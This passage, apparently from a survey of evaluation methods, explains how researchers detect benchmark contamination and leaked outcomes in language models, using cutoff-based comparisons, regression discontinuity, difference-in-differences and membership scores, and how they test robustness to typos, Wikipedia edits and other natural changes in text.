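For each of five leading models, Zhang and Stadie kept only the questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's documented cutoff, and split them at the median date. Memorised outcomes should not have helped with either half, but GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. MiniMax-M3 showed no significant difference between the halves (0.017).

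Each model's period began at its own cutoff, so the periods differed between models. When Zhang and Stadie gave all five models the same questions, which resolved between March and July 2026, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's difference fell from 0.061 to 0.008. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the size of the difference depends on the length of the period the questions cover, as expected from the recency effect.

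The shared period is consistent with other explanations. If the crowd was easier to beat on the earlier questions, every model would show the same pattern. Some training data may also have run a few months past the documented cutoffs, since questions from March 2026 onwards could still be clean in that case. Zhang and Stadie think the shared period is evidence against this, but it rules out only a long overrun. An overrun would also have had to happen with four models from three developers, so the recency effect or a change in the questions seems more likely. Either would make the usual check wrongly flag a clean model as contaminated.

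### Why more questions don't help

Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot separate leakage from the recency effect. Let $m(g)$ be a model's average Brier score on questions that resolved $g$ days after its cutoff, with $g$ negative for earlier ones. Let $m_0(g)$ be what the score would have been without memorised outcomes, and $L(g)$ the improvement due to them. Lower Brier scores are better, so

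$$m(g) = m_0(g) - L(g), \qquad L(g) = 0 \text{ for } g \geq 0$$

The tester observes $m_0$ directly after the cutoff, because there is no leakage. Before the cutoff, the tester observes only the difference between $m_0$ and $L$, and can't work out either value from that alone.

Knowing $m_0$ after the cutoff would help if $m_0$ had to follow a known pattern over time, but the recency effect can take any shape. All the scores are therefore consistent both with no leakage, in which case the model really was that good on older questions, and with leakage that greatly raised its scores on them.

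The average improvement from leakage can therefore be anything from 0 to 1 minus the average score observed before the cutoff. If that average is 0.15, the range is 0 to 0.85. More questions would make the estimate of 0.15 more precise but would not narrow the range. The upper end is unrealistic because, without its memory, the model would have to be completely certain and wrong every time. Further assumptions about the model's real ability can narrow the range, but they cannot be derived from the scores.

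### A partial memory goes a long way

Leakage can improve a forecast even if the model doesn't remember the outcome outright. Zhang and Stadie treat a leaked forecast as a mixture of an honest forecast and the true outcome:

$$P = (1-w)P_{\text{honest}} + wY$$

Here $w$ runs from 0, for no leakage, to 1, for complete recall. The mixture leaves only a fraction $1-w$ of the honest forecast's error. The Brier score squares the error, so it shrinks to $(1-w)^2$ of its honest value $b_0$, and the improvement is

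$$b_0 - (1-w)^2 b_0 = b_0\,w(2-w)$$

At $w = 0.5$, the factor $w(2-w)$ is 0.75, so a model that is halfway to recalling the outcome gets 75% of the full inflation. Suppose that without leakage it would have given a 40% forecast for something that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. Leakage at $w = 0.5$ raises the forecast to 70%, which scores 0.09, an improvement of 0.27 out of a possible 0.36. At $w = 0.3$, the model still gets 51% of the full inflation.

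The inflation also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without the leak. If the model would have given 90% to something that happened, perfect recall improves its score by only 0.01. The share of questions that leaked is therefore a poor guide to the effect on the average score, because most of the inflation comes from outcomes to which the model would have given a low probability.

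The 75% figure applies only to the Brier score. If a model would solve a programming problem without recalling the solution with probability $p_0$, and reproduces the solution from memory with probability $w$, memorization raises its chance of success by $w(1-p_0)$, so halving $w$ halves the inflation.

To check the formula, Zhang and Stadie introduced leakage deliberately. They further trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on about 95 million tokens of text that included news-style documents about 988 of the forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. They randomly varied the number of documents per question from none to 64.

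With no documents, the two copies did equally well. One document per question improved the informed copy's Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. At 64, the improvement ranged from 0.010 on the fifth of questions that were easiest for the uninformed copy to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's predictions fell within the 95% interval in seven of ten groups. It overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the documents.

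### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

One remedy, which economists call regression discontinuity, uses the date of the cutoff. General knowledge of a subject should go stale gradually, whereas memorised outcomes should stop at the cutoff. A sudden worsening at exactly that date therefore points to leakage. In the notation above, the jump is

$$J = \lim_{g \downarrow 0} m(g) - \lim_{g \uparrow 0} m(g)$$

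Using the jump in scores at the cutoff to measure leakage assumes that the model's performance would otherwise have changed smoothly through the cutoff, and that the tester knows the date to within about a month. It also assumes that reading the older outcomes doesn't change how the model answers questions about later ones. Even if these assumptions hold, the jump measures leakage only near the cutoff, and the model may have memorised more about earlier years.

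The fall in scores is smaller when the training data contains little about outcomes from the last few months before the cutoff. It is also smaller when the outcomes were practically settled beforehand, as in an election with decisive polls. A small fall is therefore weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated.

In the planted-leakage experiment, the informed copy showed a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, and the uninformed copy showed one of 0.012. The ordinary before-and-after comparison also distinguished the two copies, with differences of 0.053 and 0.001, so the experiment shows that the jump can detect leakage but not that it does so better than the ordinary comparison. The jump also overstated the average benefit on the planted questions, which was 0.024, so subtracting it from the model's score would have overcorrected. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were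 "no". The informed copy began to lean towards "no" on all questions, which hurt its performance slightly on the older questions but more on the newer ones, where "yes" was more common.

On LiveCodeBench's dated programming problems, Zhang and Stadie measured each jump relative to newer models whose cutoffs came after all the problems. GPT-4o showed a jump of 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a jump of 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither showed a significant jump at any other date in the comparison. When Zhang and Stadie adjusted for problem difficulty, GPT-4o's jump barely changed, while the interval for Claude's just included zero. The same method gave GPT-5 a jump of −11.9 points. Helpful memories can't produce a negative jump, so the comparison models were evidently a poor match for GPT-5.

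Zhang and Stadie compared forecasting by DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with that of two models with January 2026 cutoffs and found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. The smallest effects the test could reliably detect were between 0.053 and 0.111, depending on the model. Planting sixteen documents per question had improved scores by only about 0.04, so the test could easily have missed leakage with an effect of that size.

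A second comparison gave some evidence of leakage in GPT-5.5. ForecastBench stores forecasts that the related models GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 made before the outcomes, so these can't contain leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage over them dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). This was larger than any jump Zhang and Stadie found at dates without a cutoff (at most 0.048). But only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. When they moved the assumed date 60 days earlier, the jump disappeared, although a real one in December should still have shown up as about 0.042. That check had only 18 questions from before the earlier date, so it doesn't refute the finding, but the evidence for leakage in GPT-5.5 is suggestive at best.

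### Comparing with a model that can't know

The other remedy, difference-in-differences, uses a similar model with a cutoff before all the questions. Its fall can't come from memorised outcomes, so the tester subtracts it from the fall of the model under test. In this invented example, the model under test has the same scores as before:

| | Before the tested model's cutoff | After it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
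| Model under test | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Comparison model | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The estimated leakage is (70 − 55) − (50 − 40), or 5 points, so the adjusted score on the older questions is 65%. The comparison model scores 20 points lower on those questions, which doesn't affect the estimate as long as both models' scores would fall by the same amount if neither had memorised anything. The comparison model must also not have seen any of the questions in training, and both models must be tested on the same mix of questions.

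The equal-fall assumption is hard to satisfy. A model with an earlier cutoff has read less about the run-up to the older events, so recent background may raise its score on them less than it would raise the tested model's score without leakage. In the extreme case, a comparison model that can only guess would score 50% on yes-or-no questions in both periods. Its score would not fall, so the tester would attribute all 15 points to leakage.

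Zhang and Stadie tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for leakage by comparing its results with those of a model whose cutoff precedes all of the questions. Qwen did better by 0.060 on questions that resolved before July 2025 than on later ones. For GPT-5, the comparison model, the difference was 0.040, which leaves 0.020 as the estimate of leakage. The 95% interval, from −0.063 to 0.074, includes zero, so this is no evidence of leakage. When they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-5, the estimate rose to 0.055, because GPT-3.5 Turbo scored almost the same in both periods.

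Four other models also showed no significant leakage when compared with GPT-5. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, had significantly negative estimates, which suggests that the comparison with GPT-5 overcorrected for them. The result also doesn't rule out leakage in Qwen3.5. Its developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so it may have been trained on outcomes from both before and after July 2025, and leakage that helped equally in both periods would cancel out.

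A related method examines a model's stated reasons instead of its scores. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split each explanation into single claims, checked when each claim became publicly knowable, and weighted the claims by their effect on the forecast. On 827 questions that resolved after the cutoffs of all three models, claims that became knowable only after the supposed forecast date carried 0.2–0.6% of the weight, compared with 1.0–5.2% on 1,942 older questions. With a date-restricted web search, the share on the newer questions rose to 16.7–18.5%. The method can detect only leakage that appears in the explanation.

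### Rewritten questions can hide the fall

A temporal test can also miss contamination because of how its questions were written. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the online archive arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. It used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into questions that take several steps of reasoning. After automatic filtering and human checks, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained. Eight models with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025 answered them.

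Scores did not generally fall. In physics, all eight models did better on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs. In mathematics, six did better, while Llama 3.3 70B fell by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5. Across all 16 comparisons, scores rose by an average of 2.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78. That interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 16 results were independent, but the models all answered the same questions.

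Zhang and colleagues suggest that the number of trivial papers may have grown, making later questions easier. If so, the easier questions could have hidden a fall in scores.

They then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five important terms from each paper's abstract. The table shows how accuracy, as judged by a language model, changed after the cutoff. The first three models answered questions from 400 of these papers, and the other three answered questions from papers in RealMath, an earlier benchmark.

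| Model | Change in points |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5 |

All six fell, though the changes for the first three are small. Even if those 2,000 blanks were split evenly between the two periods, chance alone could move a score by about four points either way. Llama 4 Scout improved by half a point on one measure of word overlap. The two kinds of question also test different abilities. Filling in a missing term depends on familiarity with a field's current vocabulary, so the recency effect could lower those scores even if no abstracts had been memorised.

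An experiment with LiveCodeBench gives a closer comparison because it keeps the underlying problems the same. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 of the problems, changing names and settings but not how they are solved. In one example, numbers in an array became weights in a list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear fall in scores after the cutoff on the original problems, but no fall was visible on the rewritten ones.

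Rewriting had a weaker effect on questions about news events, which were drawn from Wikipedia's record of current events. o4-mini reworded each question but left the answer options unchanged. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fall shrank from 2.65 points to 0.62, GPT-4o mini's shrank from 7.59 to 4.99, and GPT-4's fall of 1.04 became a rise of 2.81. Some of the fall was likely to remain, since rewording a question doesn't supply a fact that the model never read.

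To find out why wording matters, Zhang and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a model's probability of giving a particular answer. They took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2 7B and ranked them by influence among 10,000 documents from that data. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions and in the top three for all of them. For the 40 model-written questions, it ranked first for seven and in the top three for 10.

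A difference of 31 to 7 is far too large to be chance, even with only 40 papers, but it does not establish how much the model relied on memory. A fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract word for word, so the method would probably rank the paper highly regardless of memory. The result is better evidence that rewriting weakens the link between a question and its source.

Text transformation can therefore hide the fall in scores that a temporal test is meant to detect. If a language model writes the benchmark questions from dated papers, the tested model's scores may stay level across the cutoff even if its training data included every older paper. In Zhang and Stadie's terms, rewriting lowers $w$, the extent to which the model can use what it remembers. This helps in measuring skill, because memorised wording inflates the score less. But level scores do not show that the older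 papers were new to the model.

A tester who uses both methods should first compare scores on the original problems before and after the cutoff, then report scores on the original and rewritten versions for both periods. For example, a model might score 60% on the original problems from before the cutoff and 45% on those from after it. If it scores 46% and 45% on the rewritten versions, rewriting probably removed an advantage on the older problems. If it scores 60% on the rewritten versions in both periods, rewriting probably made the newer problems easier.

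### What a model without memory would score

Testers also look for memorised outcomes by giving a model a date and asking what happened. They often assume that a model that had not memorised the answer would do no better than chance. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, tested this assumption in a study of models that read statements and minutes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates.

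For each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, they asked models whether the first official estimate of US economic growth was above or below 2% a year. They measured performance by AUC, which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter (above 2%) as more likely to be strong than a randomly chosen weak one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

Their baseline was ChronoGPT, a family of small models with one version for each year, each trained only on text from before a fixed date. For every quarter, they used a version whose training data ended before the year the estimate came out, so it could not have memorized the estimate. This combination of versions scored 0.48. They also gave all the questions to single versions and to seven ordinary open models released in 2024. The table shows some of the results.

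| Model | Outcomes it could have read | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT, matched to each quarter | None | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 cutoff | 47 of 100 | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 cutoff | 99 of 100 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Probably most | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Probably most | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | Probably most | 0.83 |

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that models can score about 0.64 on outcomes that were not in their training data, but the training data of the version with that score could have included 47 of the outcomes. That version scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, which its training data could not have covered. Other versions support the conclusion better. The one with a 2019 cutoff scored 0.70 on 21 later outcomes, though the interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89.

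A model can beat chance in this way without any information about the quarter itself. Strong and weak quarters cluster in time, so a model that associates certain years with growth may be right or wrong about many of them at once. One version from DatedGPT, a similar family of models, scored 0.33 on 17 outcomes that could not have been in its training data.

The problem was worse when Arunkumar and colleagues asked whether the committee had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. Date-matched versions of DatedGPT scored 0.79 on 31 changes that could not have been in their training data. By the usual standard, that score would have looked like strong evidence of memory. The researchers could not identify the cause and drew no conclusions from the test.

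On the growth questions, six of the seven ordinary models scored significantly higher than the date-matched ChronoGPT after correction for multiple comparisons, which is decent evidence that they remember which years had strong growth. But the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.66, well above the date-matched model's 0.48 but almost the same as the 2011 version's 0.64. A careful tester would run several memory-free models on the same questions and report the range of their scores.

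The study's other attempts to find or measure memory gave null results:

- **Single versions.** Versions of ChronoGPT and DatedGPT did not score reliably higher on outcomes they could have read than on those they could not. The differences ran from −0.19 to 0.12, and all five intervals included zero.
- **Quarters within a year.** After allowing for the wording of each quarter, the ordinary models scored 0.53 to 0.62 when they had to tell strong from weak quarters of the same year. None of these scores was significantly above chance.
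- **Familiarity of the text.** Min-K%, a score based on a text's least predictable tokens, is supposed to reveal whether a model trained on it. Among documents of the same type and year, it could not separate those found in OLMo 2's training data from the rest (AUC 0.54).
- **Gains in forecasting.** Models that might have known the outcomes changed the error of real-time growth forecasts by between −0.9% and +3.4%, where a positive figure is an improvement over the date-matched ChronoGPT. None of these changes was significant.

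The forecasting result doesn't rule out an advantage from memory. The test used 150 forecasts covering 50 quarters and could reliably detect only improvements of at least 8.8–13.1%, depending on the model. A real advantage of 5% would probably have gone unnoticed.

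## How new the test text is and whether results carry over

A model may have seen plenty of text like the test items even if the tester edited them or chose them from after the model's training cutoff. The web is full of typos, tweets and Bible verses, and a news story published after the cutoff may quote a speech from before it. A tester who wants to draw conclusions about generalisation therefore needs some evidence that the text was unfamiliar to the model. Even then, the results may not carry over to the unfamiliar text that people actually write.

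### Searching the training data

If a model's training data is public, as OLMo's is, the tester can search it. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that can look up exact phrases in a trillion tokens of text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a version built on a different kind of index, which in effect sorts every position in the collection by the text that starts there, so all the copies of a phrase end up next to each other. A search finds that block, whose length is the number of copies, then locates each copy in the original collection and reconstructs the surrounding text. The researchers searched three large collections for benchmark items this way, and they print contaminated items from seven benchmarks along with the web pages they came from.

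An exact search misses any copy that differs by one character, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a test item is new. It's best to search separately for the edited item, the original item, the original with its answer, and each misspelling or unusual phrase. For example, "A tence and beautifuly acted flim" is probably nowhere on the web, but "flim" certainly is. If only the misspellings turn up, the sentence seems new, but the model may have seen the misspellings before. If the original turns up with its answer, the model may have memorised it.

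Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, also looked for near matches. They took passages from Wikipedia and compared each one with the text on the same article in a model's training data. A small sentence-embedding model turned each text into a vector $e$, and the passage $x$ received the score

$$s(x) = \max_{d \in D} \cos\big(e(x), e(d)\big)$$

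where $D$ is the training text with the same article title. A score near 1 means that the model read something very similar.

This kind of score measures similarity of meaning, so it suits tests that change the content but is a poor fit for typo and style tests. A film review rewritten in biblical English should still score close to the original because it means roughly the same thing, even though its form may be much rarer.

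Searching public web data can suggest that a closed model was trained on a test item, but can't rule it out. If a model was trained on Common Crawl and the item appears there, its training data quite possibly included the item, but an item missing from Common Crawl may still be in the developer's own crawl or in a private dataset.

### Guessing from the model's probabilities

Some testers try to infer from a model's probabilities whether it has read a text. One such membership score, Min-K%, uses only the tokens that the model found hardest to predict:

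$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})$$

Here $M$ contains the $K$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. A text outside the training data usually contains a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, so a high score is supposed to mean that the text was in the training data.

This goes wrong when the texts come from different periods. Suppose a tester tries the score on 500 news articles from 2022, all in a model's training data, and 500 from 2025, after its cutoff. The score separates the two groups well, but it may be picking up only the difference in date. The later articles contain the names of new ministers and products, which are unlikely tokens for any model whose training data ends in 2023. The earlier articles would be fairly predictable even if the model had read only other reports of the same events.

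Changes in writing habits can cause the opposite error. The FreshBench results suggest that recent scientific papers are easier to predict because researchers now write more like ChatGPT. If so, those papers would get membership scores that wrongly indicate the models had trained on them.

A fair test of a membership score compares texts of the same kind and period, some from the training data and some not. When Arunkumar and colleagues ran such a test on central-bank documents, Min-K% performed barely better than chance. Membership scores also don't work on misspelt items, because a typo is an unlikely token and lowers the score even if the model has memorised the original.

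### Typos that were new by construction

The surest way to know that text is new to a model is to control all of the model's training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* did this with a small model of 25 million parameters, trained on 650 million individual characters of children's stories that the paper assumes are free of typos.

The researchers studied how misspellings changed the model's internal state, but didn't test whether it could still understand the stories. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each internal vector as a combination of a few "features" from a learned list of 4,096. They took 50 stories, misspelt a chosen share of the words in 50 different random ways, and counted how many features became active. The count rose almost in a straight line with the share of misspelt words. In the layer they report, it was nearly 30% higher when every word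 had a typo than for clean text.

They also combined two signs of unfamiliarity into one score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the autoencoder's error in reproducing the internal vector $x$ as $\hat{x}$, divided by its median error $s$ on the training text. In the second term, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is how often that feature was active in training, so rarely used features add more to the score. Adding typos to half the words raised the average score by about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7.

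The score seems to capture something useful. The researchers sorted misspelt stories by score and trained copies of the model on different tenths of them. Copies trained on high-scoring stories predicted misspelt text better, with a loss (prediction error) more than 3% lower than that of a copy trained on the lowest-scoring tenth. But when 20% of the words had typos, the stories' scores overlapped heavily with those of clean stories. So even typos absent from a model's training data can leave its internal state looking fairly ordinary.

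The researchers call the extra features "spurious", meaning that the model infers concepts that aren't in the text. That may be too strong, because the autoencoder learned only from clean stories. It had no feature for a misspelt word and could only represent one as a mixture of other features.

This model is very different from current ones. OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra reports more than 15,000 times as many training tokens, and the sources of that text make it practically certain that it included typos. This model also reads single characters, so typos don't break up its tokens as they do in ordinary models. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of novelty by excluding one of the main reasons typos hurt large models.

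When the researchers repeated the count with Llama 3.1 8B, typos again activated more features. Llama was trained on web text, which surely included many misspellings. The count therefore rises whether or not typos are new to the model, so a rise can't show that a closed model's training data lacked a particular kind of text.

### When the model remembers the original question

Memorised questions complicate a transformation test. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 clean questions right. It can work out 70 of them, and it gets the other 10 only because it remembers the answers from its training data. After the edit it gets 66 right. The drop of 14 points could have come about in either of these ways:

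| | Clean questions | Edited, if the edit blocks recall | Edited, if recall survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out | 70 | 66 | 56 |
| Answered only from memory | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total right | 80 | 66 | 66 |

In the first case, the new wording made the model miss only 4 of the questions it could work out, and the other 10 points of the drop came from lost recall. In the second case, the new wording made it miss 14 of the questions it could work out. Broken items would add to the drop in both cases. The tester sees only the scores of 80 and 66, so the loss of robustness could be anywhere from 4 to 14 points.

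Applying the same edit to new questions of equal difficulty, which the model can't have memorised, shows how much the change in wording alone lowers its score. For example, if the model scores 70% on the new questions and 66% on the edited versions, the change in wording lowers its score by about 4 points.

The type of edit probably matters too. A few typos may not stop a model from recalling a question from its training data, and that recall would make the model look more robust than it is. A full rewrite is more likely to prevent recall, as it apparently did when Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite LiveCodeBench problems.

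*At the Edge of Understanding* includes a partial check of this kind. The researchers put typos into MMLU questions but left the instructions and worked examples unchanged. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for the smallest GPT-5 reasoning model. They found similar but somewhat smaller effects on MMLU-CF, a version of the benchmark designed to be free of contamination. Memorised questions may therefore explain part of the fall on MMLU, but probably not most of it. Some of the difference between the two results could also come from the benchmarks containing different questions.

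GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when 5% of the words had typos and only another 6 when the share rose to 75%. If each misspelt word lowered the score slightly, the second drop should have been much larger. A difference between the clean and edited runs other than the typos, such as how the program read the answers, would produce this pattern, so the 5% test needs to be repeated before anyone relies on its results.

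Transformed test sets also become less reliable over time, because they can end up in training data. If a developer's crawler collected the DecodingTrust style set with its labels, the developer may have trained a model on all the edited versions. That model could show no accuracy drop without being any better at reading Shakespearean English. The set's garbled sentences can help detect this. If human readers can't tell whether these sentences are positive or negative, but a new model matches their labels far more often than chance, it was probably trained on the labels.

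A tester can avoid the problem by publishing the editing method, keeping the edited items private, and making a new set from recent text for each round of tests. It makes sense to release each set after use so that other people can inspect it.

### Do artificial edits predict real ones?

Researchers in image recognition met this question first. Yu and colleagues describe the two main ways they made unfamiliar test images. ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions to existing photographs, while ObjectNet and several variants of the ImageNet dataset use different images. In 2020, Taori, Dave and colleagues compared about 200 image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that robustness to artificial corruptions often brought little or no robustness to naturally occurring changes.

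For text, Wikipedia provides a large supply of natural edits, because it keeps every past version of its articles. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used it to test reading comprehension. Their method was as follows:

1. Take the Wikipedia passages in a reading benchmark such as SQuAD and collect the full revision history of each article.
2. Find a revision in which someone changed the benchmark's passage, and use the changed version in its place.
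3. Keep the questions as they were, and drop any passage in which the stored answers no longer appear.

The changes ranged from corrections of style to vandalism. The scores of sixteen BERT-type models trained on SQuAD fell only slightly, by at most 1.0% on SQuAD 1.1 and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that can't be answered from the passage.

Wu and colleagues then compared 384 cases in which at least one model went from right to wrong after a natural edit with 384 in which every model stayed right. The apparent purpose of the edit and the amount of text changed, which artificial tests usually vary, made little or no difference. The location of the edit did matter. Among the answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the cases with a new error and 71.5% of the cases without one.

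To see whether larger models had the same weaknesses, the researchers searched for edits that defeated the BERT-type models and collected them in two challenge sets, with 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0. All 26 of the generative models they tested did worse on the edited passages. Some of the results, as percentages of answers that contained a correct answer or correctly said that there was none:

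| Model | SQuAD 1.1 set, original → edited | SQuAD 2.0 set, original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 → 85.9 | 80.1 → 75.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0 → 83.3 | 51.6 → 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.3 → 81.6 | 80.5 → 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 → 73.9 | 61.3 → 55.4 |
| Falcon 7B | 53.4 → 50.0 | 32.8 → 23.5 |

These losses come from edits chosen because they had fooled other models, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary Wikipedia edit causes errors. Some of the questions may also be unanswerable from the edited text. When people checked 210 of the edits behind the BERT-type models' new errors, they could still find the right answer in 86%. If the same share of questions in the SQuAD 1.1 set is unanswerable, that is about 33 of 234. Those could account for all of GPT-4o's loss of 17 questions and most of Llama 3.1 8B's loss of 32.

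On seven further datasets, the 2025 version of the study reported average falls in performance of 3.9% to 22.2%. The largest was on DROP, where questions require counting or arithmetic, but in the version published in 2026, *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, no model's performance on DROP falls by more than 10%. DROP is also a hard case for the method because changing a number in the passage can change the correct answer even if the stored answer still appears there.

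### Passages that drift from the training data

In their other study, Wu and colleagues used the same kind of edits to test whether models do worse as a passage differs more from the version they trained on. This required public training data, so they tested eight open models, including four from the OLMo family, on six reading benchmarks. They gave every edited passage the similarity score described earlier, divided the scores into ten bands, and compared accuracy between bands. They also asked each question without the passage and removed those the model got right, since it may have known the answers already. They skipped this step for BoolQ because models guess so many of its yes-or-no answers correctly.

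Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. Across models and benchmarks, a straight line through the bands had an average slope of 66, meaning accuracy fell about 6.6 percentage points for every 0.1 drop in similarity. The slope was 84 on SQuAD 2.0 and 67 on BoolQ, but only 24 on HotpotQA, where the reader has to combine facts from several passages. The pattern held with three other embedding models, with step-by-step reasoning, and in versions of the models without instruction training.

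The most striking result is also the most doubtful. On BoolQ, OLMo 2 7B scored 71.1% in the band with the most familiar passages and 12.5% in the band between 0.1 and 0.2. Guessing "true" or "false" would get about half right, and the same model scored 48.7% with no passage, so it apparently did worse with the less familiar passages than with none.

A likely explanation is that the prompt allowed the answer "unanswerable". A passage with so little in common with any training text on its subject may have been vandalized, and "unanswerable" could then be correct but scored as wrong. For BoolQ, the researchers' check on the edited passages mainly removed very short ones, so vandalized passages may have remained. The band may also contain very few questions. If it had eight, one right answer would give an accuracy of 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 47%.

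Human readers provide the main evidence against this explanation. Wu and colleagues gave people equal numbers of questions from each band on four of the benchmarks, and their accuracy didn't consistently fall as similarity fell. If the distant passages had lost the answers, people should have struggled too. This is a better control than most studies of edited text include. However, Wu and colleagues don't state in the paper's text how many questions people answered per band, so it's unclear how large a fall the check could have missed.

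The researchers also searched the models' training data for the edited passages using the *Infini-gram* engine. They found between 0.2% and 8.7% of them word for word, depending on the model and benchmark. These copies can't easily explain the trend, since training on them would raise scores on passages that looked new.

A more serious problem is that the questions were written for the original passages. The more a passage differs from the training data, the less well it usually fits its question, which could make the question harder for a weak reader even if the training data had no effect. Comparing two models trained on different versions of Wikipedia could separate these explanations. If each did better on passages close to its own version, familiarity would be the cause.

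### Evidence for and against carry-over

Neither Wikipedia study settles whether a model's score on artificial edits predicts its score on natural ones. The most relevant evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained BERT-type models on 13 kinds of artificial edit and found that this could make them better at handling Wikipedia edits, sometimes more than training on real Wikipedia edits did. They note that Belinkov and Bisk reported the opposite for machine translation in 2018.

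Even natural edits didn't help every model. On the SQuAD 1.1 challenge set, training on them raised DeBERTa-large's score on the edited passages from 78.5 to 81.5 but lowered RoBERTa-large's from 79.5 to 76.5. The scores measure word overlap with the stored answer.

Whether results carry over also seems to depend on how realistic and how frequent the artificial errors are. In the MulTypo experiment, simulated keyboard errors predicted the effect of real typos from Wikipedia corrections well at a low typo rate but not at a high one. Naive random typos predicted it poorly at both rates.

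Speech recognition also produces errors that nobody designed for a test. Spoken-SQuAD replaces SQuAD's passages with automatic transcripts, which contain split words and sound-alike mistakes. *At the Edge of Understanding* found that Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the right answer to 60.0% of questions on clean passages and 49.5% on the transcripts. Training that pushed its internal features towards those for clean text raised the transcript score to 58.3%, but it also raised the clean score to 67.9%, so the gap only shrank from 10.5 points to 9.6. Most of the benefit was general improvement at the task, so the transcript score alone would have overstated the gain in robustness.

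### Typos in legal questions

Testers usually care whether results carry over because a particular group of people will use the model. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) consider people who go to court without a lawyer. In the United States, 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 involved at least one such person. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks measure a model at its best because experts have already organized the questions. People without lawyers may leave out important facts, bury them in a long story or rely on mistaken ideas about the law.

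To illustrate the point, they tested GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark of law-school exams. They put a typo in every fourth, third or second word by deleting a letter, swapping two letters or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. Accuracy generally fell, though not always steadily, and the ranking of the three models changed. GPT-4.1 nano sometimes began its answer by noting a likely typo. Adding irrelevant descriptions of scenery around the questions or between their sentences had similar effects.

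Lou and Shin present this as a starting point for discussion and draw no firm conclusions. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way, so chance could easily change the ranking of three models of similar ability. Some of the edits also produced real words. In their printed example, "on demand of" became "no demand fo", and a stray "no" can change the meaning of a legal question.

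The larger problem is that adding typos to a law professor's question leaves all the relevant facts in a sensible order. Lou and Shin expect people without lawyers to omit or bury such facts. The test also misspells every fourth word, which few people do. It could therefore exaggerate the harm from misspellings and fail to measure the harm from omitted or buried facts.

Their paper also describes an experiment by Toy-Cronin and colleagues (2022), in which ordinary people and lawyers wrote up legal claims from the same facts, and retired judges rated the ordinary people's claims lower overall. A better test could use naturally written pairs like these. Lawyers would first check that both versions contain the facts needed to answer a legal question, and a tester would then ask a model that question about each version. Testing the model on the lawyers' versions with typos added would also show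 how well the artificial test predicts results on the natural one.
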